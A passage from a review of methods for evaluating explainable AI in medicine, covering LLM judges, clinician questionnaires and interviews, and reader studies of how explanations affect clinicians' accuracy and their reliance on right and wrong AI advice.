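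Combining several judges is a less reliable remedy. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges decided whether AI answers were appropriate. Their kappa with one clinician was 0.30 when approval required two votes and 0.56 when it required all four. Both figures are highly uncertain because the study used only 50 answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), individual judges generally agreed with specialists about which AI tool was best, but the combined judges' rankings had an average correlation of −0.067 with the specialists' rankings.

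Researchers often check a judge on a small sample and then use it on a much larger one. *Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) compared a judge with two human annotators on 50 explanations of clinical predictions, then applied it to 1,000. A check like this has to compare individual scores, because two raters can have the same average score and disagree about every explanation.

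How well the clinicians agree with each other also matters. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, the judge's kappa with individual clinicians averaged −0.03 on the concept question, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.04. The two values are similar only because both are close to zero. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that can detect missing facts may still be unable to assess safety.

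### Mistakes and differences in practice

Buckley and colleagues note that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians who supplied its training scores. How much this matters depends on why physicians disagree.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagree, using HealthBench, a large set of health conversations in which physicians judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most of the variation in the judgments, 81.8%, depended on the particular case or was random. The criterion explained 15.8% and the physician's identity only 2.4%, so differences in strictness between physicians were not the main cause of disagreement.

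Missing information was the clearest cause they found. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. But this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information may also have affected Yeo and colleagues' results. Their clinicians could choose whether to look at the raw patient data, so two of them may have judged the same pair of explanations with different information.

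Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of physicians working within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. They also couldn't tell lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice. In a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline finding, repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time.

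Suppose an AI recommends a blood thinner for an elderly woman with an irregular heartbeat, and its explanation cites her risk of a stroke. Three cardiologists give the explanation a 3, but three geriatricians give it a 1 because it doesn't mention that she often falls. Neither group has made a mistake, and the low scores show that the explanation should mention her falls. But if one of the cardiologists gave it a 3 on Monday and a 1 on Friday, the difference would probably be noise. Researchers can distinguish these situations by recording each rater's specialty, asking for a short reason with each low score, and showing every clinician a few of the explanations twice.

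## Surveys and interviews on trust and preference

Researchers show clinicians a system, or several types of explanation, and then interview them or give them a questionnaire to learn whether they would use the system, find it easy to use or trust it in general. Grades for single explanations don't measure these things.

### The standard questionnaires

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, which people grade from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". The score is

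SUS = 2.5 × [Σ(odd grades − 1) + Σ(5 − even grades)]

and ranges from 0 to 100. Mixing the two kinds of statement guards against people who agree with everything, since someone who gives all ten statements a 5 scores only 50.

Other questionnaires measure trust in automation by combining statements of trust, such as "I can trust the system", with statements of suspicion. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, reworded one of these questionnaires for medical use. One statement in its version is that the system's explanations are "a faithful representation of its reasoning". Clinicians cannot check this, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave, so a high rating only means that the explanations seemed faithful.

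The psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues developed two questionnaires specifically for explainable AI, a trust scale and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS). The ESS covers whether people understand the explanation and whether it is useful, detailed enough and complete enough. It also covers whether the explanation helps them judge when to trust the system and when to be wary. A useful warning can therefore score high, as it can on the *CHORAL* questionnaire.

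Researchers often use only parts of these questionnaires or write their own questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many measures that appear in just one or two studies. For some, clinicians rate how closely a heat map matches their own judgment, which measures plausibility, and for others they say whether they would use the tool.

The labels can also be misleading. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), three physicians compared AI systems for "behavioral trust", which the paper defines as the physician's intent to adopt the AI's output. Physicians report this intent themselves, so it is stated trust, not reliance.

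### Which explanations clinicians prefer

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) compared four types of explanation for a model that reads intensive care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The study recruited 32 clinicians through Upwork, a freelancing website. Twenty-five (78%) were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were physicians.

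Each clinician saw one example of each type of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention, three similar past patients, and written reasons for and against the prediction. The clinicians graded how understandable, reasonable and useful each one was, then ranked all four.

Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best and 12 chose LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 people complained that its highlights, which included the words "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

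The paper says clinicians strongly preferred written reasons, but the evidence that they preferred them to LIME is weak. If the two were equally popular, 27 people would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 12 about 70% of the time. The clinicians' dislike of the attention highlights is much clearer.

Similar patients ranked worst for use in practice. Hou and Wang report an average rank of 4 out of 4, which is possible only if all five remaining clinicians ranked this type last, so 4 may instead have been the most common rank. Despite the low ranking, more clinicians agreed that similar patients and written reasons increased their trust than agreed that either kind of highlight did. A researcher who asked only about trust would have kept a type of explanation that the clinicians didn't want to use.

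The time available also affects preferences. One participant said that highlights save time, but that written reasons would be better if clinicians had more time. A single ranking can't capture a preference that changes between an emergency and a ward round.

GPT-4 wrote the reasons, but a separate model made the predictions. GPT-4 read the admission note and gave its top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome, without access to how the other model had reached it. The same text could have accompanied the same prediction from any model. The clinicians' preference is therefore evidence that they liked GPT-4's reading of the case, but it doesn't show whether they understood the model that made the prediction.

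Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand so that none contained obviously wrong or irrelevant information. This makes sense for a survey about formats, but a hospital would also get the bad explanations, so the check inflates ratings most for methods that often produce them.

The model itself was not very good. It was right for 87.9% of the test patients, but 89.6% of them survived, so predicting survival every time would have been right slightly more often. Unlike that rule, the model did identify some of the deaths. A clinician could give all four explanations top grades without learning how well the model performed.

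Preferences also depend on the alternatives offered and the data being explained. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists, nurses and other professionals about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked a SHAP chart first, ahead of a table of counterfactuals (changes in the patient's values that would have changed the prediction) and a short rule listing the conditions that led to the prediction. But in the psychosis study by Fong and colleagues, a SHAP chart of single words received the lowest rating of seven formats. Isolated words from an interview are harder to understand in a chart than seven familiar blood values.

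People sometimes rate an explanation highly mainly because they prefer its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP against a simpler attribution method with members of the public and medical students. The simpler method seemed to produce more trust and better self-reported understanding, largely because people preferred text to charts. Hou and Wang's comparison has the same problem, since the written reasons differed from the highlights in both content and format.

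Patients may want different explanations from clinicians. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study with clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. Clinicians' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which explanations a hospital should show patients.

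### Trust, satisfaction and acceptance

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery, first on their own and then with advice from an AI system. The system gave its result alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Each form of advice came with six cases, and the order varied between clinicians.

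The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moves towards the AI's recommendation:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (AI's advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends four, and the surgeon settles on three. The weight is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means the surgeon adopted it completely.

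| Average | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine the study's separate averages for faculty, fellows and residents. All four measures rose when the clinicians saw SHAP, and rose again when they also saw the interpretation.

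A higher weight of advice means more acceptance, not more accuracy. In the example, the surgeon's move from two units to three is an improvement if the patient needs four and a mistake if the patient needs two, but the weight is 0.5 either way. More acceptance only helps patients when the advice is better than the clinician's first decision. The study also found that trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance, but they could correlate just as well if the advice were bad.

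Satisfaction rose partly because the ESS asks about an explanation and the first form of advice didn't contain one, so it was almost certain to score low. Comparing SHAP alone with SHAP plus an interpretation is more informative, but the second version also gave clinicians more information and more text. The result doesn't show whether the interpretation would have worked as well without the chart.

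The answers to individual SUS statements are another reason for caution about what the total score measures. The five favourable statements account for about three quarters of the rise in usability. Agreement that the system was easy to use rose from 3.60 to 4.17, while agreement that it was unnecessarily complex barely changed (1.97 and 1.94). Agreement about complexity had little room to fall because it was already low. But the pattern could also mean that clinicians who liked the explanations rated the whole system higher, including things the explanations hadn't changed.

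In the surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9 and satisfaction from 18.0 to 31.0, much as they did elsewhere. Weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, compared with 0.43 to 0.83 in the emergency department, and the differences between the three forms were not significant in the surgical group (p = 0.67). The averages imply that this group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a real effect on their decisions. Even so, a researcher with only the questionnaires would have expected the surgeons to change their decisions about as much as everyone else.

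### Agreement with wrong predictions

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included wrong predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten COVID-19 cases, each with a prediction of whether the patient needed to stay in hospital. Five of the predictions contradicted what doctors had decided during the pandemic. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which ones.

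For each patient, participants saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the patient's characteristics affect each other's probabilities. They graded two statements adapted from the ESS on a scale of 1 to 6. One was "I find the explanation intuitively understandable", and the other was about whether the explanation helped them make a proper decision.

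SHAP received the highest grades on both statements. The infectious disease specialists chose it as the best method in 72% of their cases, but the emergency doctors did so in 44% and chose the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors have in mind. The two clinicians who thought aloud while answering averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

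Two clinicians reviewed each patient, so Bergomi and colleagues could also measure agreement. Weighted kappa was below 0.4 for every pair of clinicians and every method, so one clinician's grade for an explanation is a poor predictor of a colleague's.

The grades for the two statements usually rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.45. The correlations were weaker when emergency doctors (0.17) and less experienced clinicians (0.27) graded the decision tree. For these groups, understanding the tree had little to do with finding it useful, and a single question about helpfulness would have hidden this.

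The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86% of cases, although only half the predictions were correct. In every 100 cases, at most 50 of the 86 agreements could be with correct predictions, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

The clinicians gave no opinion before seeing the AI's prediction, so it is unclear whether the explanations misled them or they would have made the same mistakes alone. The interviews suggest that many of the wrong predictions concerned borderline patients, for whom either decision could be defended. The five correct predictions also always came first, which may have made the clinicians less careful. Even so, high grades for understanding and usefulness did not mean that the clinicians could tell good predictions from bad ones.

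Clinicians' general attitudes to AI were no better as a guide to their behaviour. The two who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%. These groups are far too small for firm conclusions, but the sceptics' high agreement is a reason not to treat an attitude questionnaire as a measure of caution.

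In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of 33 physicians agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

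### What raises stated trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals how much they trusted the AI in 16 written scenarios. The scenarios varied eight features, including the system's accuracy, whether it was explainable and whether colleagues agreed about it. The effect of each feature on trust came from a statistical model:

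| Feature | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Explainability had about six times the effect of accuracy. If professionals respond to real systems the same way, a developer could gain more stated trust by adding explanations to an inaccurate model than by improving its accuracy.

The size of that gap depends partly on the scenarios, however. If systems were either explainable or not, but their accuracy varied only between, say, 85% and 90%, accuracy had less chance to matter. There are also too few scenarios to test most combinations of features, since even two versions of each feature would give 256 combinations. The 16 scenarios are enough to estimate each feature's separate effect, but not to show, for example, whether explainability still raises trust when a system is known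 to be inaccurate, which is the most dangerous combination in practice.

Professionals also differed a lot in how much they initially trusted the AI, and demographics explained only about 6% of this variation. Two small surveys could therefore find different levels of trust just because they recruited different people, even if the groups had similar demographics.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether explanations raise trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured the effect on practising clinicians. Five reported more trust and three no effect. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation, and confusing or contradictory explanations could lower trust. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

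These results are hard to combine because the studies measured different things. One used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a sign of trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable also tended to trust them more, which may only mean that people who like AI rate it highly on everything. In a third, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, but people may not know what caused their own trust. The tally also gives a study with two physicians the same weight as the one with 295.

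One of the studies where explanations had no meaningful effect on trust in the advice involved 223 physicians reading X-rays. The non-radiologists still diagnosed more accurately when the advice was explained. Researchers who surveyed only trust would have concluded that the explanations failed.

### What interviews add

Most questionnaires record trust at one moment, usually right after a clinician first sees a system. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units about how trust develops. Eleven of the 14 mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how patients fared after the predictions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust and less once clinicians know from experience that a tool works.

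This is plausible, but none of the 14 clinicians had used an AI tool for such decisions at work. Eleven had used simpler systems based on fixed rules, and three had used no computer-based support. In interviews of up to an hour, they were predicting how their trust would develop. A better test would be to ask the same clinicians about the same tool in their first week of using it and again after six months.

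The interviewees also saw alerts about real patients, with explanations from two methods that disagreed. For one patient, the first method's top reason was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the second method didn't list that sign. Most interviewees weren't troubled by the disagreement. Six said or implied that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But every alert they saw was correct. They might have cared more if one of the explanations had been their only clue to a false alarm.

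Experience may change how much clinicians want explanations. Some interviewees thought junior staff need them more than senior staff do. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, clinicians in Bangladesh preferred the hybrid explanations, but all 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, so senior doctors might have answered differently.

Interviews can also uncover misunderstandings behind good ratings. Haas and colleagues turned the ESS into seven open questions, and 14 of their 15 interviewees said the SHAP chart helped them understand the prediction. But seven were confused about what its values meant, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A brief explanation cleared this up for most. With an ordinary questionnaire, the researchers would probably have seen a high score for understanding and left the chart's labels unchanged.

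Nine interviewees also responded positively when asked what the chart showed about the prediction's accuracy, although a SHAP chart contains no information about how often the model is right. Ten said the chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning, which is probably what reassured them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 12 of the 14 likewise described such agreement as a source of trust. Herman worried about this tendency.

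Clinicians' requests are often more useful to developers than their scores. Haas and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see the normal range for each blood value and how the values had changed over time. One cardiologist said a risk of 83% meant little to him, but he would call the patient immediately if the risk had risen tenfold. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the clinicians wanted to know how to act on a prediction, while the experts concentrated on technical details and performance figures. Trust also depended largely on institutions, such as the hospital that had approved the tool, and a questionnaire about explanations would miss this.

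Clinicians are the best source on what confuses them, what information they lack and whether they have time to read an explanation, but a much weaker source on whether the explanation improves their decisions. Their answers to that question can be wrong in either direction. The Pavia clinicians gave SHAP good grades but accepted most of the wrong predictions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 people in which participants made better decisions when they saw how well an AI had performed on similar past cases, but didn't report understanding the AI any better.

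## Experiments on whether explanations improve clinical decisions

Researchers can test whether an explanation improves decisions by having people make decisions with and without it and counting how many are right. This takes longer than a questionnaire and requires cases with known answers. Experiments that also collect ratings can show whether the explanations people like also improve their decisions.

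### Ratings and decisions on the same task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an experiment of this kind with members of the public. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI made a recommendation for each meal and was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 participants, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 also saw explanations. The explanation was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized for half the meals, and four photographs of similar meals for the other half.

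Explanations did well on every measure. Accuracy was 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations, average trust was 3.17 and 3.56 out of 5, and average helpfulness was 3.26 and 3.78. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have correctly concluded that adding explanations was a good idea, but might have chosen the wrong type:

| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
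| Trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants trusted and preferred the lists but noticed more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. This difference does not show up in overall accuracy, which works out to about 73% for the lists and 74% for the photographs. Participants could have reached 75% by copying every recommendation.

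A second experiment tested a common shortcut called a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. The 183 participants were equally accurate with both types of explanation (64%). Most (62%) preferred the similar meals, whereas participants in the first experiment had preferred the other type. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions can accept a recommendation without much thought.

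They also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through a decision may therefore change which explanation people prefer, so interviews that use this method call for caution.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The participants weren't clinicians, so the study shows that ratings can mislead, but not how often they do in medicine.

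### How a reader study works

In a typical reader study of explanations, clinicians decide on their own, then with the AI's advice, and then with the advice and an explanation. The change from the first decision to the second measures the effect of the advice, and the change from the second to the third measures the effect of the explanation. If a study skips the second step, researchers may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the advice.

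Some studies take the same clinicians through all three steps. This removes differences in skill between groups, but if the explanation always comes last, the effect of practice or a second look at the case can be mistaken for the effect of the explanation. Other studies randomly assign clinicians to groups, which avoids that problem but requires more participants.

Accuracy is usually the main outcome. Many studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on diseased cases and accuracy on healthy ones. A doctor who calls every mole harmless has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare cancer is. Studies may also record how confident clinicians are in each decision, but higher confidence is useful only if it comes with higher accuracy.

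Researchers also need to analyse right and wrong advice separately. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

change in accuracy = p × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

A persuasive explanation can increase both the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of incorrect advice. In the meal experiment, accuracy with the lists was 3 points higher than with the photographs when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, the two types of explanation would lead to equal accuracy when the AI was right about 83% of the time, and the lists would do better above that. The 3-point difference could be chance, but in general researchers can change which explanation does better by changing how many of the AI's mistakes they include.

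### Measuring appropriate reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured appropriate reliance with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both are 100%. A physician who always copied the AI would have a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%.

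In one study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and both reliance rates were about 64%.

Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. The instructions told them to do this regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. These judgments are ratings of an explanation, so they can be compared directly with the decisions that followed:

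| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support in the citations were more likely to correct their own mistakes, but also more likely to give up a correct answer, which they did in 15 of 23 cases.

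A high rating was still a good sign that the AI's answer was right. On questions rated by three physicians, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a high rating also made an answer more dangerous when it was wrong.

The study doesn't show that the citations caused this pattern, because nobody saw the AI's answers without them. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it in the sources. The evidence on wrong advice also comes from only 48 decisions.

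### Trust that rises without accuracy

An earlier study of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, had all three steps. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The explanations named the features the AI had detected, such as black dots near the edge, and marked them on the image.

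| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but the explanations added only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations. They also agreed with its mistakes more often, by about five points, though that increase was not statistically significant.

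The paper reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, which gives an exaggerated impression. Its other averages imply that each rose by only about 3.5%, trust from about 6.72 to 6.95 on a scale from 1 to 10 and confidence from about 7.52 to 7.78.

The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images. This method gives increases more weight than decreases. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average score stays the same, but the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%.

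Clinicians' trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they disagreed, a gap about twelve times as large as the increase with explanations. Trust scores in this study therefore mostly reflect whether the AI confirmed the clinician's own diagnosis. They are a poor guide to whether clinicians rely on the AI appropriately, since a clinician and an AI can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

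In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), radiologists read chest X-rays with a model that was about 75% accurate. For three findings, including an enlarged heart, they trusted the explanations of wrong predictions more than those of right ones.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up to the melanoma study, did find an improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, and balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). A true improvement of one or two points would be consistent with both studies. But the dermatologists in the follow-up had already diagnosed the same images in the previous phase, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again.

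### When helpfulness ratings match performance

Helpfulness ratings did better in a small ultrasound study. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from images of the head, without their usual measurements. The participants assessed 65 images on their own, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations that compared parts of each image with similar parts of earlier images.

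The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The second drop was not significant (p = 0.6), but that test treats the stages as if different people took part in each. A paired test on the ten published individual changes is more suitable, and it still gives a p-value of about 0.35.

The average change was small, but individual changes were large. With explanations, error fell by up to 7.1 days for six clinicians and rose by up to 4.6 days for four. Clinicians who agreed more strongly that the explanations had been helpful tended to improve more. The correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74, so these clinicians seem to have known whether the explanations had helped them. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of prescribing, in which the reported usefulness of explanations did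 not correlate with their influence on decisions.

With ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to −0.9. The helpfulness ratings may also reflect mainly who was willing to follow a good model. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians could improve by following it more closely. When explanations were added, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and that person's error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and that person's error rose by 4.4 days. With a poor model, the clinicians who liked the explanations most might have done worst.

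Nicolson and colleagues also had to define appropriate reliance for numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right. They count reliance as appropriate if the clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, or doesn't when it is further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

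This definition depends on whether the move was justified, not on whether the final estimate was better. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the clinician first estimates 205, and the model estimates 190. If the clinician then settles on 200, the answer is exactly right but counts as over-reliance, because the model's estimate was further from the truth than the clinician's first one. Studies that use this measure should therefore also report the final error, as Nicolson and colleagues do.

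### Effects that clinicians don't notice

In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice and different types of explanation. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with a simulated AI that was about as accurate as experts. The type of explanation affected their diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of it. Clinicians can't report an effect they aren't aware of, so asking these physicians which explanation had helped them would have been an unreliable way to choose between the types.

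*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between ratings and performance. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which included CT or MRI images.

| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
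|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant. Yet the radiologists rated all three kinds of output about equally helpful, so their ratings did not show which one led to the best results.

The reason step-by-step reasoning did best is less clear. Spitzer and colleagues argue that it lets radiologists check the logic and reject mistakes. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 31% with short answers, and 80% with the list of five. The list had an unusually high error rate, but the reasoning doesn't seem to have protected radiologists any better than a short answer did.

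A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues tested this using only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with short answers, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They note that this test excludes the cases where the AI could make the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

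Like the clinicians in Pavia, the radiologists gave no answer before seeing the AI's, so they may have made some of the mistakes they shared with GPT-4 on their own. The two rates in the citation study avoid this problem because they start from the physician's first answer.

Explanations can also reduce one type of error without reducing another. In the medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with unexplained AI advice and 83.8% with explanations (p = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come entirely from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that the radiologists wrongly saw a lesion in about 32% of healthy images without explanations and 23% with them. Fewer false alarms would spare some patients unnecessary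 tests.

### Does expertise explain the different results?

AI advice usually improved accuracy in these studies, but the results differ on what explanations add and how much harm wrong advice does. This is possibly because non-experts have less knowledge than experts to check an explanation against, so they have to take more of it on trust.

The largest test of this idea is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published under a new title in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. Each participant saw 12 images and one form of AI support. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the members of the public:

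| AI support | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons from a language model did best overall because the AI was right about ten of every twelve images. If it had been right about only six, the same effects would have made all four forms of support harmful on average, and written reasons the most harmful.

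Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu adds that for less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

The physicians' task makes this hard to judge. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few right answers that wrong advice could change. If a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, the physician has followed bad advice but accuracy stays the same. The members of the public started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

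Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was right. This measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Someone with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI would get two images wrong about 78% of the time, and most physicians saw only two or three images with wrong advice. The students may have deferred more, known less, or both. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

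Other studies give mixed evidence on whether expertise affects who benefits from explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, explanations helped non-radiologists, but Nicolson and colleagues note that the specialists did not improve significantly. In the first melanoma study, more experienced clinicians benefited slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.2), but the follow-up found no such relationship (−0.08). Experience did not predict who would benefit in the ultrasound study either. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning worked best for both general and specialized radiologists.

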